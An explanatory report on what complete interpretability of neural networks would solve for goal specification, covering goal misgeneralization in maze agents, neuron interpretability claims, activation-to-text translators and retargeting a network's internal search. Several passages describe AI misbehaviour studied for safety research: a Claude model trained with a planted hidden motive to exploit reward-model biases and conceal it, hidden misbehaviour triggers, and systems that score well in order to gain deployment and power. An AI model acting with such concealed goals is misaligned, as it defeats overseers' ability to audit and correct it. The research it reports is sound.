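# What complete interpretability of neural networks would and would not solve for goal specification

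## What does the thought experiment assume, and what is it meant to test?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights, which set how strongly each of its simple processing units affects the units it connects to. Engineers choose the network's layout and a way of scoring its outputs, but a training algorithm sets the weights. It runs the network on many examples, each time shifting the weights slightly in whichever direction would have improved the score. When the trained network receives a new input, it uses the weights to compute further numbers called activations, the last of which are its output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of an image network whose early layers come to respond to edges and later layers to faces, without a programmer coding either.

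Goal specification is the task of getting a neural network to pursue the goal its makers intend. A developer can write the goal of an ordinary program into its code, but a neural network has no line of code that contains its goal. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a colleague's remark that these systems are "grown more than they are built" and traces many of the risks of AI to the resulting opacity.

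The thought experiment takes that diagnosis to its limit by supposing that people could read, understand and predictably edit everything a network computes, which this report calls complete interpretability. It is meant to test whether making the system pursue the intended goal would then be easy. If opacity is the only obstacle, it should be. Amodei himself leaves a question open when he supposes that we knew all of a model's concepts and circuits and then writes, "So what?" He was asking how anyone would use that knowledge, and for goals the answer turns out to be long.

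### What training selects for

Training scores a network on what it does. Two networks that do the same things for different reasons therefore get the same score, and nothing in the procedure favours the one with the better reasons. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on how AI systems come by their motives, shows how different those reasons can be. One system might aim at high scores for their own sake. Another might want power in the long run and score well because that gets it deployed. A third might have only a collection of habits, each of which happened to raise its score. All three would act alike in training but could act very differently afterwards.

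Training can also spread traits that the reward does not measure. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tests this with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology that relates the change in a trait to how closely the trait varies with success. In the simplest experiment, the reward depends only on a hidden quality of each action, and a separate trait correlates with that quality but does not affect the reward. The trait becomes more common when the correlation is positive and less common when it is negative. A trait that no available action displays cannot spread or decline, however well it would correlate with the reward. The experiment is a toy model, a small table of actions and probabilities, but the mechanism requires only a correlation.

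### Outer and inner alignment

The makers of a system can choose a bad goal, or they can choose a good one and get a system that pursues something else. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues named these two problems in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019). Outer alignment means closing the gap between what the programmers intend and the objective they train on. Inner alignment means closing the gap between that training objective and the objective the trained system itself works towards, if it has one. In their example, an agent is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. If it is then placed among blue doors and red objects that are not doors, it may go for the doors or for the red objects, since both behaviours are consistent with its training.

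These definitions assume that the system gets its goal through a training objective. Someone who could edit the network directly would not need one, so the thought experiment needs slightly broader definitions. Here, the target is the goal that someone proposes to write into the network. Outer alignment is then the problem of choosing a target that is good to pursue, and inner alignment is the problem of making the system pursue that target rather than something else that training happened to produce.

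The meanings of "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" have shifted. Evan Hubinger's *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) describes outer alignment as the problem of overseeing systems smarter than we are, and inner alignment as the problem of making sure that models behave well "for the right reasons", so that they also behave well where nobody can check. Hubinger thought at the time that AI developers had already encountered the inner problem, though in an easy form, but had not really encountered the outer one.

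Some researchers think the split between outer and inner alignment does harm. Alex Turner argues in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022) that alignment doesn't require finding an objective that is safe for a clever agent to optimise directly, and that finding one looks harder than alignment as a whole. He sees a training objective as a tool for shaping a network, which need not describe what people want. He is probably right that the split is a poor guide to training. In the thought experiment, though, the split serves only to classify failures, and it still works for that because failing to say what one wants is different from failing to get it, whatever method one uses.

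### The mouse that went to the corner

The standard demonstration of the inner problem comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022). They trained a network to steer a mouse through randomly generated mazes, using reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat actions that earn rewards. The network earned its reward when the mouse reached the cheese, which they always put in the upper right corner during training. When they later moved the cheese, the mouse still navigated unfamiliar mazes easily, but it went to the upper right corner instead of to the cheese.

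Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation: outside its training conditions, the system keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The reward was correct, since the mouse received it only for reaching the cheese. A badly written reward tends to produce a system that scores well while doing something its makers dislike, whereas this mouse scored badly on the reward used to train it. The failure does not depend on the network containing an explicit goal and a planner. The experiment concerns behaviour and does not establish what is inside the network.

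More varied training can reduce this failure. In a second game, where a character runs through a level to reach a coin, randomising the coin's position in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced it. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) looked for a training method that still works when such revealing levels are much rarer. They first explain why ordinary training can fail to prevent the problem. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, that the cheese is away from the corner in a share α of the training mazes, and that training stops once the average reward is within ε of the best possible. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses at most α on average, so if α is no larger than ε, training can stop without correcting that behaviour.

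Their remedy changes what training aims at. An adversary picks the mazes, and it looks for the ones where the current policy π (the rule by which the mouse chooses its moves) has the greatest regret:

regret(π, maze) = best reward any policy could get in that maze − reward that π gets there

A corner-seeking mouse has high regret exactly in the mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, so the adversary presents more of those mazes until seeking the corner is no longer rewarded. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy within ε of the optimum on this measure is also within ε of the best possible reward after deployment, whatever the mix of mazes there.

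The proof covers idealised training, and the experimental results were more mixed. Under ordinary training, the mouse learned to seek cheese only when the cheese was away from the corner in at least about 10% of mazes. The regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. The strongest of them worked at every share above zero that was tested, but only when an exact maze-solver calculated the regret. When it used a realistic estimate instead, it did worse than ordinary training on a harder task with keys and chests. The approach also assumes a reliable reward for the true goal in the rare cases that matter, so it addresses the inner problem by assuming the outer one is solved.

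It is hard to guess beforehand which wrong goal a system will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It usually chose the gem, matching the original goal's colour rather than its shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to seek coloured shapes in mazes and tested each on pairs of objects. Shape tended to matter more than colour in these agents' choices. Giving each object a single score predicted about 90% of the choices between pairs held back from the fitting. Traces of a goal from a first round of training also remained after a second round with a different goal. Brown and Young can forecast much of this from an agent's training history. That is real progress for a small maze with a few dozen objects, but it still falls some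 way short of being able to inspect a network and see what it will seek.

### Four things "fully readable" can mean

The thought experiment assumes that we can look inside a neural network, but this assumption can be stronger or weaker. "Everything in the network can be read, understood and edited" has at least four meanings.

1. Access: people can see every weight and activation and can change any of them.
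2. A causal account: people know, in the network's own terms, what each part computes and how it affects the rest.
3. Translation: people can state that account in human concepts such as "cheese" or "what the user asked for".
4. Predictable editing: people can say in advance what a given change will do.

One of the cheese networks shows how different these are. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined its internals. During training, the cheese was placed somewhere in a five-by-five region at the upper right, but the network went for that corner less consistently than the usual account suggests. In about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it reached the cheese roughly 71% of the time, and it was more likely to do so when the cheese was close.

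Anyone who has the network's file can print all of its roughly 3.5 million weights. Developers of the largest models have the same access to their own systems, but they have not learned from it what goals those systems pursue. A full printout is complete, but it doesn't explain anything. Good explanations, according to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), compress what we observe by exploiting its regularities.

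A causal account of a network must make claims about its mechanism that could turn out false. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) includes this requirement in its definition of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer networks. The field's explanations must be about the model itself, describe causes, and be falsifiable. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that how well an explanation fits a model is well defined. They treat separately a conjecture they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, which they say must be true for the field to succeed. The separation matters because an explanation can fit a network perfectly and still be useless to a human reader.

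Mini and colleagues produced a partial translation. Midway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, called channels, each laid out like a coarse map of the maze. By eye, the team found 11 channels that are active where the cheese is. To test that label, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from other mazes. When the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, the mouse's most likely move at the point of choice changed in 40% of cases. When it was in the same place, the move still changed in 11% of cases, which shouldn't happen if the channels encoded only the cheese's location. The label is therefore good but incomplete, because the channels also carry something that nobody has named.

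Editing worked about as well as that would suggest. Setting a single activation out of 32,768 to a high value often sent the mouse to the matching spot in the maze, with or without cheese, though this did not work for every spot. Editing all 11 channels did slightly better, and actually moving the cheese did better still, which means the network had other cheese-seeking mechanisms that the team had not found. Complete interpretability would reveal them. Even then, we could predict only what the edited network would compute on a given input, because the inputs it receives and the effects of its outputs depend on the world outside it.

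### How much the translation gives away

The thought experiment can assume too much when it moves from a causal account to a translation. Suppose a mouse's cheese was always in the corner during training. Its network had no need to represent "cheese" and "corner" separately, so it might track a single quantity that goes with both and matches neither. A flawless causal account would describe that quantity but contain nothing that translates as "cheese". There is a hint of this problem in the coin game, where one part of the network picks moves and another estimates how promising a situation is. The second part gave its highest value to standing at the wall where the coin used to be, while the first kept moving right, even through the wall when the experimenters made it passable. There may be no good answer to which of these is the network's idea of the coin.

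Ontology mismatch is the problem that the concepts in which people state a goal may differ from those in which the network represents the world. Assuming from the start that one can be translated into the other removes much of this problem, because a translation can exist only where the network has something that human words pick out. John Wentworth's post *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022) proposes to set a system's goal by pointing its internal search at a chosen target. The plan depends on the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that many different learners arrive at roughly the same concepts, and Wentworth remarks that interpretability can easily fail altogether if the hypothesis is false. He also expects that people will have to compose the target from the network's own concepts, since the network may not already represent it as a single concept. *The pointer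 resolution problem* adds that, even if only a weak form of the hypothesis holds, the network may well have concepts for the things people care about, but those concepts may be very fuzzy.

The answer to the thought experiment depends on what "complete interpretability" means. If it means only access to the network's internals, nothing changes, because we already have that. If it means a causal account plus predictable editing, people can steer the system precisely, provided they can work out what to steer towards in the system's terms. If it also includes a translation between those terms and human ones, the task looks much easier, but partly because the translation has been assumed. The thought experiment is more informative if it grants the causal account and predictable edits in full and leaves open whether a good translation exists.

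### Removing one difficulty by assumption

Wentworth's post is also an example of the method. He complains that proposals for aligning AI tend to lay out an elaborate scheme and then mention that everything would go better with great interpretability tools. He starts by assuming the tools exist and asks what is left to do. He concludes that, given his assumptions about concepts and search, the inner problem disappears and the outer one is unchanged. *The alignment problems* recommends looking for more partitions like this, made by adding an assumption to the original problem. It finds the division into inner and outer too vague to guarantee that solving both parts would solve the whole problem.

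If a difficulty remains when people can see and change everything inside the network, then opacity did not cause it, though opacity may still make it worse. A vague goal does more damage in a system that nobody can inspect, and removing the opacity would reduce that damage without making the goal any clearer. The reverse inference is weaker, because a difficulty that disappears under complete interpretability might also have other solutions. The work on regret suggests this, since it addresses the inner problem without looking inside the network.

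For the mouse, complete interpretability would settle nearly everything. An engineer could find whatever draws it to the corner, remove it, strengthen whatever draws it to the cheese, and know beforehand that the edit would hold in every maze. The cheese is clearly the right target because the experimenters designed the game so that reaching it wins. A system that runs a company or advises a patient has no such predefined target, so its makers would still have to decide what goal to give it, even if they could rewrite the network at will. Researchers disagree about whether that remaining difficulty applies to intelligence in general or is specific to neural networks.

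## How close is anyone to reading and rewriting a whole network?

Developers have full access to their own models, but they don't know what most of the computation does and can't be sure what an edit will do until they try it. The most disputed advance of 2026 concerns neurons, the smallest working parts of a network.

A neuron is one of the network's simple processing units, and its activation is a single number that rises for some inputs and not for others. One way to read a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and note which ones activate it. A neuron that responds only to dogs presumably represents dogs. But most neurons that researchers examined this way responded to more than one kind of thing. One neuron in an image network responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

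The standard explanation was superposition, the idea that networks store more concepts than they have neurons by representing each concept as a combination of activations. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives an example in which two neurons represent five concepts. If neuron A is at 0.5 and neuron B at 0, the pair means "dog"; if A is at 1 and B at 0.5, it means "apple". Concepts that occur together can be confused, since "dog" and "heart" at once may look like "apple", but the scheme is still useful if such collisions are rare.

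On this view, reading neurons one at a time is hopeless, and researchers first have to unpack the combinations. From 2023 they trained separate small networks to do that, with early success on tiny models. A later guide on the same blog, *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, reports that later results were disappointing. Different teams produced different maps of the combinations in the same model. A combination that supposedly meant "God" also responded to vaguely awe-inspiring text, and sometimes to text with no logical connection to God. For practical jobs such as detecting lies, the maps generally did no better than simpler methods.

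### The case that neurons were readable all along

On 15 October 2026 Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 paper that made the cat-and-car neuron famous, and he now thinks the field misread the neuron. He argues that it detects a V shape, which a cat's pointed face shares with the front of a car. It also responds to pool tables but not to a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell, as Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* (2026) reports. On 30 October he revised the essay to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars and that the V shape is the feature they share, according to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*.

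Cammarata's general explanation is what he calls recursive generalisation. In one example from his essay, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, a neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then grew to detect "diy" and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each thing it learned to detect was related to the one before, though the first and last have little in common. Another neuron responded to "pr", to web addresses full of apparently random characters, and to some Bengali. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali, and found "pr" words there too.

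Researchers can use neurons as the units for reading and rewriting a network if each neuron groups related things, but they will have to find better units if neurons mix unrelated ones. Cammarata also expects the work to get easier as it goes on, because understanding one neuron limits what the neurons connected to it could be doing, much as in a crossword.

He estimates that about 90% of the neuron poles in Qwen3-32B, a large open language model, each do a single main job, though many also respond to a few related things. (A pole is one direction of a neuron's activity, so positive and negative activations count separately.) Around 7% do two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. He reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026), he calls the audit preliminary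 and the essay a working hypothesis, with a technical companion paper still to come.

### What the percentages count

Many readers compare the 90% with a figure of 1.7% from three years earlier. In 2023, while at OpenAI, Cammarata interpreted that share of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. Mowshowitz thinks the essay is important but oversold (one OpenAI employee hoped it would turn alignment into a "normal science"), and he warns that the two figures are not directly comparable.

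The 1.7% and 90% figures describe different networks and measure different things. The 1.7% is the share of neurons that the automated tools of 2023 could explain. The 90% is the share of poles that a researcher with much better tools judged to have one main job. Counting poles instead of neurons also raises the second figure, because a neuron with one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative would pass twice.

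Cammarata's return to GPT-2 XL makes a fairer comparison because it keeps the network the same, although the tools have improved and the standard for counting a neuron as having one meaning has changed. He now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 of the network's 307,200 neurons have just one main meaning, Hindustan Times reports. The margin of error for a sample of that size is only about four percentage points, but the choice of what counts as one meaning can change the result by much more.

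Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look like mixtures to him. He called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK. His objection is reasonable, because a neuron that responds to both "iy" and "do it yourself" could have one meaning with an offshoot, or two meanings with a shared history. A stricter test would give someone only the label and ask them to predict which new inputs will activate the neuron. "V shape" would probably do better on that test than "cats and cars", since it covers the pool tables, but it isn't safe to assume the same of 90% of the labels.

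Large language models also still show superposition. Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore of MIT examined the output layers of open language models with up to about 70 billion parameters. Each model has to represent tens of thousands of tokens (words and pieces of words) in a space of only a few thousand dimensions. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* reports that the models represent all of them with overlapping vectors, and that the overlap is inversely proportional to the model's width. The study doesn't look at single neurons, so it doesn't refute Cammarata. Each neuron could have one main function while the activations that carry information between layers still overlap, and a complete reading would have to account for both.

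### Translating activations into text

Anthropic has tried a different approach, which ignores individual neurons and turns a whole list of activations directly into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built the translator from copies of the language model they wanted to read. It works like this:

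1. The researchers run text through the original model, which they keep frozen, and record the activations at one point in the text and one layer of the network.
2. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, takes those activations as input and writes a short description of them.
3. Another copy, the reconstructor, takes only the description and tries to produce the original activations.
4. A training algorithm measures the error and adjusts both copies to reduce it.

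Nobody knows the correct description of an activation, so the method scores the round trip instead. A description that allows a good reconstruction must contain much of the information that was in the activations. The measure is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) ÷ (average squared distance of activations from their mean)

A reconstructor that always produced the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. After preliminary training on summaries by Claude, Anthropic's language model, the systems start at about 0.3–0.4, and they finish at 0.6–0.8. So even in the best case, the reconstruction misses about a fifth of the variation.

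The score does not require the English to mean what it appears to mean, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs without the preliminary training, the text turned to gibberish while the score went up. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for such a code in the finished systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which suggests that they depend mostly on the ordinary meaning of the text.

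The descriptions also contain many false statements. For a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage never mentions. Broad themes are more reliable than details, and a statement that recurs over several neighbouring words is more likely to be true. Researchers can check statements about the input against the input itself, but they have no such check for statements about what the model was computing, which are the ones that would reveal a goal.

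The best test so far used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 with a planted motive. Its makers first trained it on documents about an invented research paper, which listed 52 biases of the systems that score AI models' answers, such as a preference for chocolate in recipes. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these biases and to hide this. An AI agent had to work out what lay behind the model's odd behaviour. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, without access to the training data, the agent found the motive in 12–15% of attempts with the translations and in under 3% without them, even when it had other interpretability tools.

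That is a large improvement on the earlier tools, but the agent still missed the motive more than 85% of the time in a model that certainly had one. The result also depended on where in the network Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked. A translator trained just before the middle produced text about biases in the scoring system. One trained two-thirds of the way through often mentioned particular biases but not the scoring system that connected them. Reading every activation would take too much computation to solve this problem, since the translator produces about 500 tokens for each one. Even on a single transcript, it becomes impractical beyond about ten thousand tokens.

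The method makes the network readable only in the sense of providing a partial translation. It gives no causal account and does not reveal the algorithms the network runs. The verbaliser is itself a capable language model, so it may add inferences that the original network never made.

### Changing what a model computes

Steering means adding a chosen vector to a model's activations while it runs. The weights stay as they are, and the effect ends when the addition stops. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the vector by editing text. They changed a description, ran the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference between the two results, Δ. If h is the original activation vector and ‖h‖ its length, the steered version is

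h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖

where α sets the strength of the push.

Researchers tried this on Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet whose first line ends with "grab it". At the line break, the translation already mentioned "rabbit" as the coming rhyme. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the translation, also replaced the carrots and the rhyming words, and used the edited text to steer the model. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit". However, the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were strange, such as one with a bracketed note explaining that the line was meant to be slightly humorous.

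The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the reconstructed one instead of adding a difference. This did nothing on Opus 4.6. It worked consistently on the older Haiku 3.5, but there they had trained the translator at the layer where previous research had located the planning of rhymes. To change a plan, an editor apparently needs to know where in the network the plan has its effect, as well as having a correct description of it.

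Another experiment comes closer to editing a goal. The user asked for an odd number, but the instructions to the model included a formula that rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description at a single point in those instructions. This made odd answers much more common, and increased them more than a random push of the same kind did. Every answer was still a number. However, small changes to the prompt also altered the original behaviour, so it is hard to tell from this experiment how much an edit would do to a firmly established goal. The result also did not seem to replicate on the version of the model that Anthropic offers to the public.

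Steering also has to be weak. When the researchers steered Opus 4.6 towards or away from treating its situation as a test, they mostly kept the strength to about a tenth of the typical activation size, where the output generally stayed coherent.

Changing the weights is a bigger commitment, because the new weights apply to every later input. Developers mostly do it by further training, which doesn't require them to know which weights do what. Further training is powerful, as the Haiku model with the planted motive shows, but its side effects can be baffling. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or Spanish. The translations referred to the user's supposed native language long before the answer began, which led researchers to suspect the training data. They found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still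 in the original language. The model had apparently learned to guess what language a user "really" spoke. Good interpretability tools helped explain this afterwards, but to edit the model predictably, developers would have had to foresee it before training on those examples.

### Two teams change course

Two of the best-known interpretability teams no longer treat complete understanding as their main aim. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the Google DeepMind team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems directly relevant to making advanced AI go well. The team now measures its progress on test tasks that stand in for those problems. The post recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and inventing new ones only when those fail.

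Nanda had already been moving toward this position. In an interview recorded with Robert Wiblin in July 2025, he argued for combining partial understanding with other safety techniques, and said that identifying 90% of the concepts a model uses, 90% of the time, would be a real help. In a talk about the change, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, he pointed to Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could detect that it was being tested, where a simple difference between two sets of activations had been useful and the pursuit of near-complete understanding had not.

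A commenter on the DeepMind post replied that the most important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use. Newton and Darwin, for example, could hardly have predicted what their theories would change before developing them. That is a fair argument for letting some people keep trying, but not a reason to think that success is near.

Anthropic's team followed in December 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus on a long-term effort to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, and now favours work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months. The change is partly a matter of urgency, because newer models do more reasoning without writing it down, so reading their output catches less, and real incidents of misbehaviour need investigating. It also reflects results, since a complete account of a model's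 mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors that use such tools, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

The announcement came seven weeks after Cammarata's essay, but it describes a shift over the whole previous year, so it is not a judgment of the essay. Neither team showed that complete understanding is impossible. They decided that partial understanding would be useful sooner, which is probably right for a team with models to check this month.

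### What a guarantee would add

Suppose that Cammarata's figures hold up and that researchers come to understand 97% of a network's parts. If a behaviour depends on 100 parts, and each independently has a 97% chance of being understood, the chance that all 100 are understood is 0.97^100, or about 5%. Real parts are not independent, and a few gaps might not matter much, but a small unexplained remainder can still affect most of what a network does.

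Correctly labelling every part would not resolve Nanda's other worry, which is about combinations. In his example, reported by Hindustan Times, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could be part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one that represents socks. A network with a million neurons has about 500 billion pairs, not counting larger groups. Researchers can test the combinations they suspect, but they can't tell from a list of labels which ones to suspect.

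Reading part of a network can be enough to prove that a mechanism exists, because one clear case is sufficient. Proving that a network contains no mechanism of a certain kind is much harder. Replacing a goal requires that kind of proof, because an engineer who writes in a new goal must know that no mechanism left over from training still steers the network towards a different one. The maze network from the previous section had such leftovers, since the channels that researchers identified were not its only means of seeking cheese. A language model might have a hidden trigger that makes it misbehave only on rare inputs, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their translator might never describe it.

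Without a guarantee, developers have to rely on testing. If a model passes all of 10,000 randomly chosen tests, they can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. That still allows up to about 300,000 failures in a billion requests, and the bound applies only if the requests resemble the tests. Complete interpretability would let the engineer work out what the edited network computes on untested inputs, including those on which the old goal would otherwise have resurfaced.

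## How would one set a network's goal by editing it?

An engineer who can predict the effect of any edit still has to decide what to change. John Wentworth's *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* proposes "retargeting the search", which leaves almost all of the network unchanged. If the network contains a general planning procedure that takes a goal as its input, the engineer can replace that input, and the network's existing knowledge and skill will then serve the new goal.

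The proposal needs two assumptions. One is some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, so that the network ends up with an internal concept for something worth aiming at. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, imitation of a human, and corrigibility, which is a system's willingness to let people correct it, change its goal or switch it off. The other assumption is that training produces a general-purpose search inside the network. He takes the argument for this from the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues that named the inner alignment problem. Given both assumptions, there are three steps:

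1. Find the network's internal concept for the chosen target.
2. Find the internal search process.
3. Point the search at the concept, either by rewiring the search or by setting its input directly.

The last step could mean overwriting activations on every input, as steering does, or making a lasting change to the weights that produce them.

### What counts as a search

Wentworth's follow-up post, *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), defines a general-purpose search by its input and output. It takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves the problem or does well on the goal. Many readers had misunderstood "search" to mean listing possible plans and throwing out the bad ones, which he calls "babble and prune", and they doubted that training would favour anything so wasteful. With ten decisions to make and ten options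 for each, such a process would have ten billion plans to consider.

Wentworth argues that such a thing can exist by pointing out that people have it. He lists some of the jobs that an acquaintance, Benito, had to do over a couple of years, including building a prototype of an office, finding housing for 13 people with two days' notice, shipping books abroad by Christmas, and moderating online debates. Benito did most of these only once and still did them decently. The jobs also required gathering information and carrying out plans, but the proposal needs only the ability to find a promising plan.

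People find these plans by considering one constraint or smaller problem at a time, rather than listing every possible plan. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might start with the calendar, because free time is scarcer than shops. Once they have a free slot, they choose a shop near wherever they will be, and then remember that the frozen food has to go straight home, which may mean choosing a later slot. If ten decisions with ten options each can be settled one at a time, there are only a hundred options to consider instead of ten billion combinations.

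One reader asked whether solving the smaller problems still involves trial and error. Wentworth replied that trial and error is fine once a problem is small, and that most of the work is breaking the big problem down.

Wentworth expects the search to be retargetable mainly because it breaks problems into smaller ones. To find a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can first look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco, using the same procedure with different endpoints. A procedure that calls itself in this way must accept many different goals, because each call has its own goal. Wentworth adds that training tends to favour compact solutions, and one reusable search is more compact than a separate routine for each kind of problem.

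A commenter on the 2025 edition of *The Plan*, Wentworth's yearly statement of his research strategy, defends the idea from introspection. When the commenter imagines having quite different goals, the plans they come up with are almost as good as their usual ones. This suggests that people can separate planning from their goals, at least for short periods. Researchers disagree about whether trained networks are built this way.

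### One search, two goals

A search that accepts any goal is of little use if it takes too long. Practical searches therefore rely on heuristics, which are shortcuts for choosing which options to try first. The standard example is A* (pronounced "A-star"), which Hart, Nilsson and Raphael introduced in *A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* in 1968.

Suppose that A* has to find a path across an open grid of five columns and five rows, moving one cell at a time up, down, left or right. It keeps a queue of cells it could examine next and always takes the one with the lowest value of

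f = g + h

Here g is the number of steps taken from the start to that cell, and h is an estimate of the number of steps left. For a cell at (x, y), a natural estimate is the number of columns plus the number of rows between it and the goal:

h = |x − goal's x| + |y − goal's y|

The search starts in the bottom left corner, at (0,0), and the goal is in the top right, at (4,4). Reaching the cell (x, y) takes x + y steps, and (4 − x) + (4 − y) steps remain, so f = 8 for every cell on the grid. This is correct because every cell lies on some shortest route, so A* should rank them all equally.

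Now move the goal to the bottom right corner, at (4,0). The estimate becomes h = (4 − x) + y, which gives

f = (x + y) + (4 − x) + y = 4 + 2y

The value is 4 in the bottom row, 6 in the row above, and 12 at the top. A* starts at (0,0) and queues its neighbours, (1,0) with a value of 4 and (0,1) with a value of 6. It then takes (1,0), (2,0), and so on along the bottom row to the goal. It examines five cells, including the start and the goal, and leaves the cells in the row above in the queue.

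Changing one input, the position of the goal, redirected the whole procedure without any change to the rule for choosing cells, the list of legal moves or the formula for h. In Wentworth's proposal, the network's concept for the target corresponds to the coordinates (4,0).

The heuristic also had to change with the goal, which happened automatically here because its formula includes the goal's position. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, questioned whether that would happen in a capable AI system. In the comments under *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, he pointed out that heuristics for A* are usually very specific to the setting and the goal. An engineer would have to change the heuristic as well as the goal, and might have no idea how to write the new heuristic even if they knew exactly what the target should be.

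### Where the heuristics come from

Wentworth replied that a search can generate its own heuristics by relaxing the problem, which means ignoring some of its constraints. The search solves this easier problem and uses the answer as a guide to the original one.

Hasegawa-Johnson (2021), in the lecture *The “animal kingdom” of heuristics*, uses this procedure to derive the estimate in the grid example by removing the walls from a maze. With the walls back in place, the real route may be longer than the estimate, but it can't be shorter. As long as h never overestimates the distance, the first complete route that A* finds is a shortest one.

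The 8-puzzle shows how much this helps. A player slides eight numbered tiles around a three-by-three tray until they are in order. If tiles could jump anywhere, the number of moves needed would be the number of tiles out of place. If tiles could slide over one another, it would be the sum of their distances from where they belong. Hasegawa-Johnson gives typical figures for puzzles that take 24 moves to solve. A search with no heuristic examines about 54 billion positions. Using the number of misplaced tiles as a heuristic reduces that to 39,135, and using the sum of the distances reduces it to 1,641. Both heuristics also work for a different final arrangement, because they only compare the current position with whatever target they are given.

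A person devised those relaxations, but a program can also produce them. *The FF Planning System* (Hoffmann and Nebel, 2011) describes a planner that receives each task as a set of facts, a set of actions and a goal. Each action makes some facts true and others false. To get its heuristic, FF ignores the second kind of effect. If a van drives from the depot to the shop, then in the relaxed problem it is at the shop and still at the depot, so the planner never has to bring it back. FF quickly finds a plan for this easier problem and uses the plan's length to estimate how far away the real goal is. It estimates the distance to a different goal in the same way.

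FF outperformed every other fully automatic planner at an international competition in 2000. At the 2002 competition, according to *Where 'Ignoring Delete Lists' Works* (2011), 7 of the 11 general-purpose planners used some form of this technique. So Wentworth's answer to Shah describes something that engineers have built many times. But they wrote these programs by hand, with an explicit place for the goal and a complete description of what each action does. The planners are evidence that a trained network could contain such a search, but not that any network does.

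Wentworth also argued that many heuristics need no change, because they depend on the environment more than on the goal. For someone with a full calendar, finding a free slot first is a good way to plan a meeting, a holiday or a trip to the cinema. It is less useful to someone with plenty of free time, whatever they are planning. He reasoned that all problems in one environment share constraints, such as the laws of physics and limited time and money, and that the same few constraints usually cause most of the difficulty.

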